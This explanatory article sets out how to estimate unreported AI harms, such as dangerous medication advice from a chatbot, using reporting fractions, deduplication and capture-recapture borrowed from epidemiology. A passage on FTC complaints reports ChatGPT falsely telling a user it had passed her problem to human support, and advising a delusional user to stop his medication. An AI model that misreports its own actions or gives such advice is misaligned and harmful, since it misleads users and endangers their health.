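# Estimating how common AI harms are when most go unreported

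## Why complaint counts fall short of the harm

The number of complaints that companies and regulators receive about AI systems is usually a poor measure of the harm those systems cause. Most people whom an AI system harms or fails, for example by giving bad medical advice or reinforcing a delusion, never complain, and those who do are not typical of the rest. Epidemiologists have long faced the same problem with food poisoning and drug side effects, and they have developed ways to estimate the unreported cases. Their methods work fairly well for AI, but their figures for food poisoning and drugs do not apply to it.

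A *harm case* is one event that meets the written definition of the harm being counted. A *channel* is any route by which harm cases enter a record, such as in-app complaints, a regulator's inbox, court files or the press. In an invented example, a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medication advice, such as telling a user to double a dose. The company behind it has a folder of complaints and wants to know how many harm cases actually occurred.

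### The steps to a complaint

Before a harm shows up in a complaint count, the user has to notice that something went wrong and blame the chatbot rather than the drug, the illness or her own misreading. She then has to know where to report it, think the report is worth the effort, and send it. Finally, someone has to keep the report and file it under the right heading. If a support agent files a complaint about a wrong dose under "billing", people counting wrong doses won't find it.

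Complaints that reach a regulator can show how others get lost. Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* reproduces several that Americans sent to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, about OpenAI's ChatGPT. In one, a mother in Utah reports that ChatGPT was advising her son, who was in a delusional breakdown, not to take his prescribed medication. She had not complained to OpenAI because she could not find a contact number. Plenty of people would have given up then, without going to the FTC. A complainant in Pennsylvania wrote that ChatGPT had repeatedly and falsely promised that it had passed a problem on to human support and that help was coming. Gizmodo could not verify either account, but the second points to a way of losing reports that older products hardly have. A user can complain to the chatbot itself and believe that she has reported the problem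 when no human has received the complaint.

Research on medicines offers more evidence on why people who know that something went wrong still don't report it. *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (Costa, Abeijon and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 13 studies. In ten of them, patients didn't report because they did not recognise the reaction, or did not know that they could report it, or how. In six, patients found reporting too much work or kept putting it off. Some said that the authorities had done nothing with earlier reports. (The FTC does not respond to each complaint either, according to FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools*.) Even people who consider complaining often don't. In the Norwegian survey *Doctors are to blame for perceived medical adverse events*, about 41% of the people who believed they had suffered an adverse event considered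 complaining, and about 11% complained in writing.

Organisations have no settled way to classify the AI complaints they receive. Matias and Zhang (2026) point out in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that no standards exist for AI incidents, so two organisations that receive the same complaint may well record it differently, or one may not record it at all.

### The reporting fraction

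The *reporting fraction* of a channel is the share of all harm cases that the channel records. Call it r. A case has to pass every step, so r is a product of conditional probabilities:

r = P(notices) × P(blames the AI, given that she notices) × P(knows where to report, given both) × P(thinks it worth the effort and files, given all three) × P(someone keeps and correctly classifies the record, given that she files)

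The "given" in the third term means that it covers only people who have reached that step, not all users. Suppose a survey finds that 40% of all users know where to report a problem. If the people who notice bad advice also tend to know their way around the settings menu, the share among them will be higher than 40%.

Now put some guesses to the invented chatbot. Half of the users who get dangerous advice notice it. Of those, 0.6 blame the chatbot; of those, 0.4 know where to report; of those, 0.5 go through with it. Let the company keep and classify every complaint perfectly, so that the last factor is 1. Then

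r = 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.06, or 6%.

Out of every 100 harm cases, 50 people notice the harm, 30 blame the chatbot, 12 know where to complain, and 6 do. The losses at each step combine to leave 94 cases unreported. The *multiplier* is one divided by the reporting fraction, here 1 / 0.06 ≈ 16.7, so each complaint represents about 17 harm cases.

Errors in the four guesses multiply too. If each guess were 0.1 higher, r would be 12.6% and the multiplier about 8, while if each were 0.1 lower, r would be 2.4% and the multiplier about 42. Two sensible people could differ by that much at every step, which would make their estimates of the total harm differ fivefold.

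Epidemiologists therefore measure the steps between illness and report where they can. *Nontyphoidal Salmonella Infection, Guangdong Province, China, 2012* does this for a common cause of food poisoning. A household survey found that 38.6% of people with diarrhoea had sought medical care. The hospitals in the study took samples from 45.3% of the diarrhoea cases they saw and tested 29.9% of those samples. Multiplying these rates gives an estimate that only about 5% of people with diarrhoea had a sample tested, before allowing for tests that miss the infection or confirmed cases that go unreported.

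Drug safety researchers have measured the overall rate of under-reporting. In *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, Hazell and Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had found adverse reactions through intensive data collection, and calculated what share of those reactions never reached the official reporting systems. The median was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98%.

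The median reporting fraction was therefore 6%. This matches the figure for the invented chatbot, but the match is not evidence about real chatbots. The spread is more informative than the median. If 82% of cases go unreported, the actual number is between 5 and 6 times the reported number, and if 98% go unreported, it is 50 times. The median of 94% unreported can't simply be applied to AI either, because health professionals file most reports of drug reactions (patients sent only 9% of them in 2014, according to Costa and colleagues), and a person using a chatbot alone has no professional there to file a report.

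Some reporting channels capture a much larger share of incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft are reported to the US aviation regulator, which has at least ten other systems that feed reports into its main one. The fraction reported depends on the harm and the channel, so it has to be measured for each.

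### Who goes missing

The 94 missing cases are seldom just like the 6 recorded ones, so a single multiplier can't correct the counts for every kind of harm. Suppose a group of cases, such as the severe ones, makes up a share w of the total and has a reporting fraction r₁, while the average over all cases is r. That group's share of the complaints is then w × r₁ / r. Groups that report more readily than average are therefore overrepresented in the complaints, and those that report less readily are underrepresented.

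Food poisoning shows how large the undercount can be. In *Foodborne Illness Acquired in the United States*, Scallan Walter, Cui and colleagues (2025) corrected American laboratory counts for undiagnosed cases. Their multiplier was about 39 for *Salmonella* illness as a whole, but 1.5 for cases that led to a hospital stay. Between 25% and 29% of patients in the laboratory records had gone to hospital, depending on the strain, compared with about 1% in the corrected totals (12,500 hospital stays among 1.28 million illnesses). Someone with only the laboratory records would think salmonella much rarer than it is, and much more dangerous to the average person who catches it.

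Small differences at each step are enough to produce this. The previous edition of *Foodborne Illness Acquired in the United States*, from 2011, used survey figures in which 35% of people with bloody diarrhoea sought care, and 36% of those gave a stool sample. For people whose diarrhoea was not bloody, the figures were 18% and 19%. The sicker patients were about twice as likely to complete each step, so they were nearly four times as likely to complete both (12.6% compared with 3.4%).

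Serious harms are sometimes reported more often than others, but many still go unreported. In five general-practice studies reviewed by Hazell and Shakir, 95% of all adverse drug reactions and 80% of the more serious ones went unreported, so the true totals were about 20 and 5 times the reported numbers. In hospital studies, however, the median underreporting rate for serious reactions was still 95%. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction that is hard to overlook. The national monitoring programme received reports of 4% of the 674 episodes over six years.

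Very severe harm can also leave the victim unable to complain. PolitiFact recounts the case of Adam Raine, who died by suicide after long exchanges with ChatGPT. His parents brought the case forward with a wrongful-death suit against OpenAI in August 2025. If no relative reads the chat log, or none can afford a lawyer, such a death would probably go unreported in every channel. People too ill to write also depend on others to complain for them. *Comparison of complaints to the intensive care units* found that, at a Taiwanese hospital, family members and surrogates made most of the complaints about intensive care, which drew fewer complaints than the hospital's inpatient wards overall.

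Language and social standing also affect who complains. *If They Help Us, We Can Help Them*, a study of a hospital in northern Australia, quotes an official report that found Indigenous people "grossly underrepresented" in complaint figures, and recommends that patients be able to complain in their first language. If a chatbot converses in dozens of languages but takes complaints through an English form, its complaint records would similarly underrepresent people who don't speak English as a first language. The evidence on age is mixed. In the review by Costa and colleagues, two studies found that older patients were more likely to report and one found the opposite. Better-educated patients reported more in all three studies that found a link with education.

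Shame also reduces complaints, but its effect is harder to document because people who are ashamed of what happened do not fill in questionnaires about it either. A user of the invented chatbot who stopped a heart drug on its advice may feel foolish and tell no one. Publicity increases reporting, but more for some harms than others. After a newspaper writes about chatbots and delusions, families can recognize and name the problem, but the article does not help someone who was given a wrong dose notice the error.

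### Complaints that inflate the count

Duplicate reports can also inflate complaint counts, as when a user, her daughter and a consumer organisation all report the same event. Wei and Heim report that in the American database of aircraft wildlife strikes, air-traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added information to another 7% that duplicated reports from elsewhere. Those duplicates can be identified because a strike has a flight number and a time, but an anonymised complaint about a chatbot often has no such details.

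Some complaints also name the wrong company or describe the wrong kind of problem. Some of those that FedScoop obtained from the FTC concern cryptocurrency services that the writers had confused with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Others name the right company but describe something outside any definition of physical or psychological harm. One in FedScoop's *Responsive Complaints* (2025) comes from a paying ChatGPT user who deleted an account by accident, lost months of work, and accuses OpenAI of misleading people about deleted data. That may be a fair grievance, but it should be counted separately. The multiplier applies to these mistakes too. If it is 17, each complaint that the invented chatbot's company wrongly accepts adds 17 harm cases that never happened.

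Complaints can also surge without any increase in harm. If a news story doubled the share of people who know where to report, from 0.4 to 0.8, and nothing else in the invented example changed, the reporting fraction would rise from 6% to 12% and complaints would double. A company that made its complaint button easier to find would get the same result, and a chart of monthly complaints would make its product look more dangerous just when the company had started to take reports seriously. A fall in complaints is just as hard to interpret, since users may have given up on reporting.

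### Failures with no outward sign

For AI, the best evidence that users stay silent about failures comes from the conversations themselves. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations from users who got free access in exchange for letting researchers publish their de-identified chats. They drew 100,000 English-language conversations at random, after removing immediate refusals and conversations tagged as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable. They then used a *judge model*, a language model that labels transcripts (here Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6), to label whether each conversation contained a failure and whether the user gave any overt sign of it.

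The judge model found some failure in 62,557 conversations, or 63%. In 79% of those, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. In 12% the failure was visible, and the remaining 9% were mixed. A company that looked only for users who got angry or corrected the AI would therefore have caught about one failure in eight. A second model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, agreed with the judge on 94% of failure labels in a test sample. But two models can make the same mistakes, and correcting for a judge's errors requires transcripts with reliable human labels.

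Users who gave "no overt sign" of a failure may still have noticed it. In the most common pattern, which Potts and Sudhof call the walkaway, the conversation just stops, and some of those users surely knew the answer was bad. In addition, 63% of the conversations consisted of a single user message, so those users never had occasion to object. Among conversations with more than one user message, half of the failures were invisible. That 50% is still high, and it is the better figure for how often people stay silent when they have the chance to object.

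The transcripts are also old. They date from April 2023 to May 2024 and come from GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. Potts and Sudhof later gave 2,000 of the single-message prompts to four newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 itself. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and the large majority of the remaining failures were again invisible. The drop is encouraging, but the high share of invisible failures deserves less weight, because no user read the new answers or had a chance to complain about them.

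Most of the failures behind these percentages are poor answers, such as a story in the wrong style or a reply to a slightly different question from the one the user asked, so the percentages are not rates of injury. An annoyed reply in the chat window is also not yet a complaint, so 12% is not the reporting fraction for dangerous medication advice. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where a wrong answer produces a program that does not run and the user often knows enough to object, but no error message alerts a user to a wrong dose.

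### Ninety-three complaints and 700 million users

In the summer of 2025, Gizmodo reported that it had asked the FTC for a year's worth of complaints about ChatGPT and learned of 93. OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users at about 700 million at the time, which works out to about one complaint for every 7.5 million weekly users. That figure could suggest either that the product is remarkably safe or that hardly anyone reports harm.

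It supports neither. The 93 complaints include subscriptions that people could not cancel and fake ChatGPT sites that cheated them, as well as a sick puppy, burned skin and several accounts of delusion. The complaints went to an American agency, while the 700 million users are spread over the world. Any rate also needs as its denominator the *exposure*, the number of occasions on which the harm could have happened, and a count of users does not measure that. For dangerous medication advice, the exposure would be the number of conversations in which someone asks about medication. Potts and Sudhof cite a figure of 2.6 billion ChatGPT messages a day in June 2025, but that cannot serve as the exposure either, because most of those messages have nothing to do with drugs.

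Most importantly, the reporting fraction is unknown. Even if all 93 complaints were genuine harm cases, the total would be about 1,550 if the FTC hears of 6% of such cases, and 930,000 if it hears of one in ten thousand. Nothing in the complaints shows which total is more likely. Having more complaints would not help. FedScoop, with its own request, found about 200 against several AI companies combined, but the reporting fraction is unknown for those too.

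To estimate unreported harm, analysts need information from outside the complaint records, which they can get in three ways. *Capture-recapture* compares two or more incomplete lists of harm cases and uses their overlap to estimate how many cases are on none of them. A *transcript audit* reviews a random sample of all conversations, whether or not anyone complained, and counts the harm cases directly. Lawsuits, press reports and surveys reveal harm cases independently of the company, so an analyst can check how many of them appear in its complaint records.

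## Defining what is counted and preparing the records

An analyst can compare complaints, random audits and court files only by counting the same thing in each. People discussing AI harm often do not distinguish between a conversation in which the user is at risk, a response that fails the user, and an injury that follows.

### Risk, failure and injury

Suppose a user of the invented chatbot misses a day of her blood-pressure tablets and asks whether she can take a double dose. She is at risk because a wrong answer could hurt her, but nothing has gone wrong yet. If the chatbot tells her to go ahead when it shouldn't, the response is a failure. If she then takes the double dose and faints, the failure has led to an injury. If she checks with a pharmacist first and is advised against it, there is a failure but no injury.

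The three counts can differ widely. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) includes a case study of chatbots and self-harm that puts the first at roughly 12 million American conversations in 2025 and the second at roughly 4 million. For the third, one database of news reports yielded three separate cases of actual harm. A headline could give any of these as the number of "AI self-harm incidents".

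Only the last count raises the question of causation. Blaming the chatbot for the fainting requires knowing whether the user would have fainted without its advice. Perhaps she would have doubled the dose anyway, or perhaps the illness was responsible. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, warn that such a question may be impossible to answer. The FDA, the American medicines regulator, similarly warns users of its public database of suspected drug reactions that the underlying disease or another drug may have caused the event. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, notes that even a perfectly measured rate of bad outcomes per AI-assisted medical decision could not show that the AI caused them. Showing that would take a controlled comparison with unassisted care.

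A failed response is easier to establish than an injury, because clinicians can judge the advice from the conversation without knowing what the user did next. The invented example therefore counts a conversation as a harm case if clinicians judge its medication advice dangerous. The total will not show how many people were hurt, which a company could learn only by following up with users.

Public databases use different definitions of an AI incident. The AI Incident Database, a catalogue that editors compile mostly from news articles, includes "near harm" as well as harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, puts events that could plausibly have led to harm in a separate category, "hazards". Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found entries in a third collection, the AIAAIC repository,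 that do not meet the OECD's definition of an incident, such as one about scientific journals that had published papers with AI-written introductions. Adding up entries from several such databases would mix events that meet different definitions, so the total would not measure any one kind of event.

### Writing the question down

Mengesha and colleagues offer a template called SORT for stating exactly what is being counted. The question takes the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" The subject (S) is who or what is at risk, the opportunity (O) is whatever exposes them to the harm, the risk event (R) is the harm to count, and the timeframe (T) is the period of observation.

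For the invented chatbot, the question could be how many conversations (S) in which a user asks about medication (O) contain advice that clinicians judge dangerous (R) per quarter (T). Changing one part changes the answer. If the subject is "users", someone who received dangerous advice in five conversations counts once instead of five times. If the risk event is "the user went to hospital after following the advice", the question is about injuries, and the count again depends on whether the advice caused them.

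A question can also be too narrow. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of counting teenage suicides that involved a chatbot. A search of the incident databases would find few full matches and many partial ones, such as adults who died or teenagers who survived an attempt. They treat a high ratio of partial to full matches as a sign that the analyst should consider widening the question. The analyst should make any change before the final count and then apply the new wording to every channel.

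Even a precise question leaves room for disagreement. Clinicians might disagree about whether it is dangerous to tell a healthy adult to take slightly too much paracetamol for one day, or how to classify advice that would harm only someone with kidney disease when the user never mentioned her kidneys. Paeth and colleagues report that better definitions and examples reduced disagreement between people classifying incidents but did not remove it. The clinicians in the invented example therefore need a written list of rulings on borderline cases, including whether to judge the advice only by what the user had told the chatbot.

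### Choosing the unit and the denominator

The count for the same problem can differ depending on the unit used. Suppose a user asks about her tablets in three conversations, and the chatbot gives her two dangerous messages in each. This counts as six messages, three conversations or one user. If she took one overdose as a result, it also counts as one event.

Events are the hardest of these units to separate. Paeth and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. A database could record this as one incident or as a separate incident for every family, and it is unclear when the harm began or ended. Conversations are easier to separate because the company's system gives each one a beginning, an end and an identifier. But some users keep one conversation open for weeks while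 others start a new one for every question, so a redesign that encouraged longer conversations could lower the number of harm cases without making the advice any safer.

Santoro argues that a count without a denominator cannot be interpreted. If reported harms double in a year, the systems may be failing more often, people may be reporting more, detection may have improved, or twice as many systems may be in use. Self-driving cars largely avoid this problem because regulators can divide crashes by miles driven. In most other areas, no one records a comparable measure of use.

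The choice of denominator can greatly change the measured rate of harm. Santoro describes three possible denominators for AI in hospitals: every output the system generates, every decision in which a clinician responds to its recommendation, and every patient encounter in which it is active. If a hospital stay has one adverse outcome, 200 outputs and 10 assisted decisions, the rate is 0.5% per output, 10% per decision and 100% per encounter. All three rates are correct, but comparing one hospital's rate per output with another's rate per encounter would be misleading.

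The invented chatbot has 2,000,000 conversations in a quarter, a total the company can read from its logs. Using this total as the denominator gives the *prevalence*, the share of conversations with a harm case. The number of conversations about medication would be a better measure of exposure, but the company would first have to estimate it, for instance by classifying a random sample of conversations. The rate per medication conversation would be higher, and it would not fall just because more people started using the chatbot to write poems. Either way, the numerator has to be in the same unit as the denominator, because dividing the number of users who complain by the number of conversations gives neither a rate per user nor a rate per conversation.

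### Applying one definition to every channel

Most complaints about chatbots are unverified, as are reports when they reach the FDA, so a raw complaint can't yet be counted as a case of harm. The first step is to check every record, whatever channel it came from, against the same written definition.

When tuberculosis researchers look for patients who never reached the national register, they need "a case" to mean the same thing everywhere. In *Assessing TB under reporting through inventory studies* (2012), Bassili, Glaziou and colleagues therefore instruct investigators to review the diagnostic tests of every participating clinic and laboratory. Investigators accept results from quality-assured laboratories as final. If a laboratory's quality is undocumented, they contact the provider and the patient to confirm the result.

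For the invented chatbot, the text of the conversation is the equivalent of the laboratory result. An in-app complaint can link directly to it, but a poison centre may know only the drug and dose the caller took, and a newspaper may print two lines of a long exchange. Clinicians can't judge advice they haven't seen, so someone has to ask the caller or the lawyer for a copy. If no copy can be obtained, the company can mark the record as "possible" and run its estimates with and without such records. Paeth and colleagues describe a similar practice, in which people who analyse the causes of incidents mark each finding as known or potential.

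Two clinicians should judge each record independently, with a third to settle disagreements. If a channel has thousands of complaints, they can start with a random sample. If 150 of 200 sampled complaints meet the definition, then about 75% of all the channel's complaints are harm cases, which is enough to correct the count. For capture-recapture, the clinicians have to check every record that goes on a list, because a sample doesn't show which of the unchecked complaints meet the definition.

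They should also verify each list without using the others. Suppose the company can find the conversation behind a poison-centre report only when the same user has complained in the app. The check would then keep only the poison-centre cases that are also in the complaint list. The two lists would appear to overlap far more than they do, so the estimated total would be too low.

### Removing duplicates

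*An Evaluation of Duplicate Adverse Event Reports Characteristics* (Janiczak, Tanveer and colleagues, 2025) explains how duplicates arise in drug safety reporting. A patient and her doctor may both report a reaction, one report may reach the FDA both directly and through the manufacturer, or someone may file a follow-up as a new case. Chatbot complaints can be duplicated in the same ways. A user who gets no answer may complain again a week later, and a support agent may open a second ticket for the same problem.

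Janiczak and colleagues had reviewers check 2,297 FDA reports by hand and found that 901 of them belonged to 237 sets of duplicates. Keeping one report from each set would leave 1,633, so the raw count was 41% too high. The sample was not random, and the share of duplicates ranged from none to 94% across the 12 drug-safety reviews that supplied the reports. The scoping review *Navigating duplication in pharmacovigilance databases* gives a much lower share, 2.5%, for VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global database. The share there was higher for reports taken from published literature (11%) and for fatal outcomes (5%). Duplicates therefore exaggerate the severity of harm as well as its amount, because deaths and published cases are the ones that several people report.

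Duplicates are hard to find because people describe the same event differently. Janiczak and colleagues compared seven fields, and the reports matched on all of them in only 39 of the 237 sets (16%). The reports in a set nearly always agreed on the country and the patient's sex, but they agreed on the coded description of the reaction in only 29% of sets. A search for identical entries would have missed most of the duplicates. Looser rules help a little. For example, the scheme in *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems* also accepts pairs in which one field is missing or differs by a single character.

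*A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance* (Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that scores pairs of reports in VigiBase to find duplicates. It compares only pairs that share at least one drug and a broad type of reaction. It adds points when details agree, with more for a rare drug than for a common one like paracetamol, and subtracts points when they differ. It subtracts less for differences that are common between true duplicates, such as the wording of the reaction. The program found between 40% and 86% of the known duplicates in the test sets. Only 54% of the drug-report pairs it flagged were real duplicates, so it can narrow down the pairs, but a person still has to decide which ones are duplicates.

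Once the reviewer has found a set of duplicates, she should merge them instead of deleting all but the first. One record may have the date and another the drug, and she will need both for the next step.

### Matching cases across channels

Capture-recapture depends on knowing which harm cases appear in more than one channel. Finding them resembles the search for duplicates, except that the analyst keeps both records and notes that they describe the same case. Each of the usual clues has its own problems:

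- **Date.** The dangerous conversation, the call to the poison centre and the newspaper article may be months apart. The analyst should match on the date of the conversation or the overdose, and allow a few days' error.
- **Place.** A poison centre may record the caller's region, while the company may have only a billing address or a rough location from the internet connection.
- **Product.** People may name the wrong chatbot, or use it through another company's app without knowing what is behind it.
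- **Account.** An account identifier is the best clue, but outside the company few records contain one. If a mother calls about her son, even the name may be different.

The drug and the advice can support or weaken a match between two records. If both records involve the same rare heart drug in the same town on the same weekend, that is strong evidence of a match. It is very weak evidence if they both involve paracetamol in London in the same month, because many unrelated records could fit that description.

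Software can also compare the text of two reports. When Janiczak and colleagues tried this on their whole sample, one threshold caught 96% of the duplicate pairs and wrongly flagged 6% of the others. Within a single review, where all the reports concerned the same drug or type of drug and the same kind of reaction, the threshold they chose caught 92% of the duplicates but wrongly flagged 30% of the other pairs. Complaints about one chatbot's medication advice are probably just as similar to each other. Comparing 120 complaints with 60 poison-centre cases produces 7,200 pairs, so a 30% false-positive rate would leave reviewers with more than 2,000 false matches.

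Public databases of AI incidents are even harder to combine. Agarwal and Nene found that the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository had only six compatible fields, including the title, date and developer. One database recorded who was harmed and the other recorded the country, but neither recorded both.

### Reports that describe many victims

A single record may stand for one person or for thousands. Mengesha and colleagues found entries in the AI Incident Database that contain hundreds of instances of a harm, and their software gives each entry a lower and an upper estimate instead of counting it as one. The OECD's incident monitor often counts one event more than once. It groups news articles in a rolling four-day window, so a later article about an old event can appear as a new incident. It also picks up general articles about a trend. In the self-harm case study, removing duplicates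 and general articles reduced 77 matching entries for 2025 to three cases.

The analyst should handle a report of many victims according to how much detail it gives about each one. A lawsuit with twelve plaintiffs, each with a date and a conversation, becomes twelve or more records. An article that only claims "dozens" of people received wrong doses can't go on a capture-recapture list, because no one can match those people to entries on other lists. The analyst can record the claim separately, with low, best and high estimates of the number of victims, after subtracting any already on the lists. An article about the general danger of medical chatbots is not a record of a harm case, though it may lead the analyst to one.

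The low and high figures may be unreliable. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which counts deaths in wars from news and other reports, publishes a low and a high figure for each event, but *The underreported death toll of wars* (Vesco, Randahl and colleagues, 2024) points out that these are not confidence bounds. The paper's survey of the program's own coders implied that the true number was on average about double the recorded one for events with a single recorded death, and about 30% higher for events with 100.

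### How matching errors change the estimate

In its simplest form, capture-recapture estimates the total number of cases by multiplying the sizes of two lists and dividing by the number of cases on both. If each list has 100 cases and 20 cases are on both, the estimated total is 100 × 100 / 20 = 500.

If the analyst misses 5 of the 20 matches, she divides by 15 and gets 667. If she finds all 20 but adds 5 false ones, she divides by 25 and gets 400. Missed matches raise the estimate because the lists seem to overlap less, which suggests that many more cases are on neither list, while false matches lower it. *Models of linkage error for capture-recapture estimation without clerical reviews* (Dasylva, Goussanou and Nambeu, 2024) describes the same two biases in official statistics, where offices often have to match people by names and dates.

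When the overlap is small, false matches distort the estimate more than missed matches do. In the example, 20 cases on the first list have a true match and 80 do not. An analyst who misses 5% of the true matches loses one, but if she also falsely matches 5% of the other cases, she gains four. The number of matches rises from 20 to 23, and the estimate falls from 500 to 435.

Leftover duplicates also distort the estimate, as do records that are not harm cases. If 10 of the 100 entries on the first list should not be there and none of them has a match, the correct estimate is 90 × 100 / 20 = 450 instead of 500, so each bad entry raises the estimate by five cases.

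Matching errors can be corrected with fairly little work. Račinskij (2020), in *Naive linkage error corrected dual system estimation*, proposes drawing a random sample from one list, carefully matching it again, and scaling up the errors found to the whole list. Suppose the analyst first found 16 matches between the two lists of 100. She rechecks 50 cases from the first list and finds 3 missed matches and 1 false one. That is a net 2 missed matches in 50, or 4 in 100, so she corrects the overlap to 20 and the estimate drops from 625 to 500.

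Račinskij tested the method on simulated populations of 1,000. In one test, the lists covered 90% and 80% of the population, 5% of true matches were missed, and 2% of the cases with no true match were given a false one. On average, the uncorrected estimate was 4.5% too high and the corrected one was almost exactly right. The correction increased random error, however. With a fifth of the first list rechecked, the standard error was about 1.75% of the total, compared with about 1.1% for the uncorrected estimate. Complaint lists cover a much smaller share of cases than these simulated lists did, so both the bias and the random error could be considerably larger.

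### How privacy limits matching

Matching reports reliably depends on details that identify people. VigiBase no longer contains patients' initials, which an earlier version of its matching program used. Barrett and colleagues report that limits on data sharing leave some reports with very little information. Because two sparse reports can be identical and still concern different patients, the earlier program did not link reports without enough detail, even if every field agreed.

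For chatbots, often no single organisation is allowed to see both sets of records. A poison centre can't simply send its callers' names to an AI company, and the company can't hand over its users' conversations. The centre could ask callers for permission to share the date and the text of the advice, or a trusted third party could do the matching and return only the number of matches. If neither is possible, the analyst can match once under strict rules and once under loose ones. Strict rules miss more true matches, which raises the estimated total, while loose rules accept more false matches, which lowers it. The gap between the two totals shows how much the estimate depends on the matching.

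### The three lists in the invented example

Clinicians at the company behind the invented chatbot have applied the same definition to every record from one quarter, and its analysts have merged the duplicates and split up the reports that covered several conversations. The in-app complaints contain 120 harm cases, the poison-centre reports 60, and the press and court records 30.

The complaints alone come to 6 harm cases per 100,000 conversations, which is a lower limit on the prevalence. The three lists have 210 entries in all, but some cases may be on more than one list. The company therefore knows of between 120 different harm cases (if the complaints include everything on the other two lists) and 210 (if no case appears twice).

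## Estimating the total from two overlapping channels

The company behind the invented chatbot has 120 harm cases in its in-app complaints and 60 in the poison centre's reports. Its analysts compared the two lists and found 12 cases on both, so the company knows of 120 + 60 − 12 = 168 different cases. It has to use those 12 matches to estimate how many more cases are on neither list.

| | Reported to the poison centre | Not reported there | Total |
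|---|---|---|---|
| Complained in the app | 12 | 108 | 120 |
| Did not complain | 48 | ? | ? |
| Total | 60 | ? | ? |

### From the overlap to a total

Suppose the poison centre hears of harm cases at random, so people who complain in the app are as likely as anyone else to contact it. Its 60 reports are then a fair sample of all harm cases. Of those 60, 12 (20%) are also among the complaints, so the complaints should contain about 20% of all harm cases. If the 120 complaints are 20% of the total, the total is 600.

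In symbols, let n₁ and n₂ be the sizes of the two lists, m the number of cases on both, and N the unknown total. The share of the second list that is also on the first should be about the same as the share of all cases that is on the first:

m / n₂ ≈ n₁ / N, so the estimate of N is n₁ × n₂ / m = 120 × 60 / 12 = 600.

This is the Lincoln–Petersen estimator, named after two biologists who studied animal populations. To estimate how many fish there are, a biologist catches some, marks them and puts them back, then catches a second batch and checks what share is marked. In the chatbot case, a complaint is the mark and the poison centre's list is the second catch.

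The estimate leaves 600 − 168 = 432 cases that neither channel recorded. The estimated reporting fraction is 20% for the complaints (a multiplier of 5) and 60 / 600 = 10% for the poison centre (a multiplier of 10). With 2,000,000 conversations in the quarter, the prevalence would be 30 per 100,000 conversations, five times the figure from complaints alone.

*Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence* (Lum and Ball, 2015) gives a second derivation that makes the main assumption easier to see. If a case has a chance p₁ of being on the first list and p₂ of being on the second, its chance of being on both is p₁ × p₂ only if the lists are independent. Replacing p₁ with n₁ / N, p₂ with n₂ / N and the chance of being on both with m / N gives the same formula.

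### Chapman's correction and the margin of error

The number of matches depends partly on luck, and having a few less raises the estimate more than having a few extra lowers it. With 12 matches, the estimate is 600. With 8 it would be 900, or 300 higher, and with 16 it would be 450, or 150 lower. The Lincoln–Petersen estimate therefore tends to be too high on average when there are few matches.

Chapman's estimator reduces this bias by adding one to each count and subtracting one at the end:

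(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1 = 121 × 61 / 13 − 1 ≈ 567.

Its variance has a standard formula, which appears in Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025), *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*:

(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)(n₁ − m)(n₂ − m) / [(m + 1)² (m + 2)]
= 121 × 61 × 108 × 48 / (13² × 14) ≈ 16,172.

The square root of this variance, about 127, is the standard error. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of 567 gives a rough 95% interval of 318 to 816. *Hepatitis A surveillance* uses the same two formulas to estimate the number of infections from two sets of case records.

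The interval is rough because it is symmetric, although chance can push the estimate much further up than down. When the overlap is small, the lower end can fall below the number of cases already on the lists. Doerfler and colleagues prefer an interval calculated on a logit scale, which for these numbers would reach further above 567 than below it. Both intervals account only for chance in the number of matches, so if the lists are not independent, the true total could easily lie outside both.

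### Four assumptions and how they fail

The population has to be closed, meaning that both channels could have recorded the same harm cases. *Estimating the size of the homeless adolescent population across seven cities*, a Cambodian study that compared two counts, warns that children moving in or out of the area between them would make the total too high. With AI conversations, a similar error can arise if the lists cover different periods. Suppose the complaints concern conversations from January to March and the poison centre's list runs from February to April. About a third of the poison-centre cases would have no possible match. If that cut the matches from 12 to 8, the estimate would rise from 600 to 900. Late reports cause a similar error, so the company should give them time to arrive before comparing the lists.

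The matching also has to be correct, since missed matches raise the estimate and false ones lower it.

The third assumption, independence, is the hardest to meet. Whether a case reaches one channel must not affect its chance of reaching the other, so a poison centre that tells callers to complain to the company breaks the assumption. Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, compare such referrals to setting aside some fish from the first catch and counting them again in the second. Referred callers add to the overlap but provide no information about how many cases are missing.

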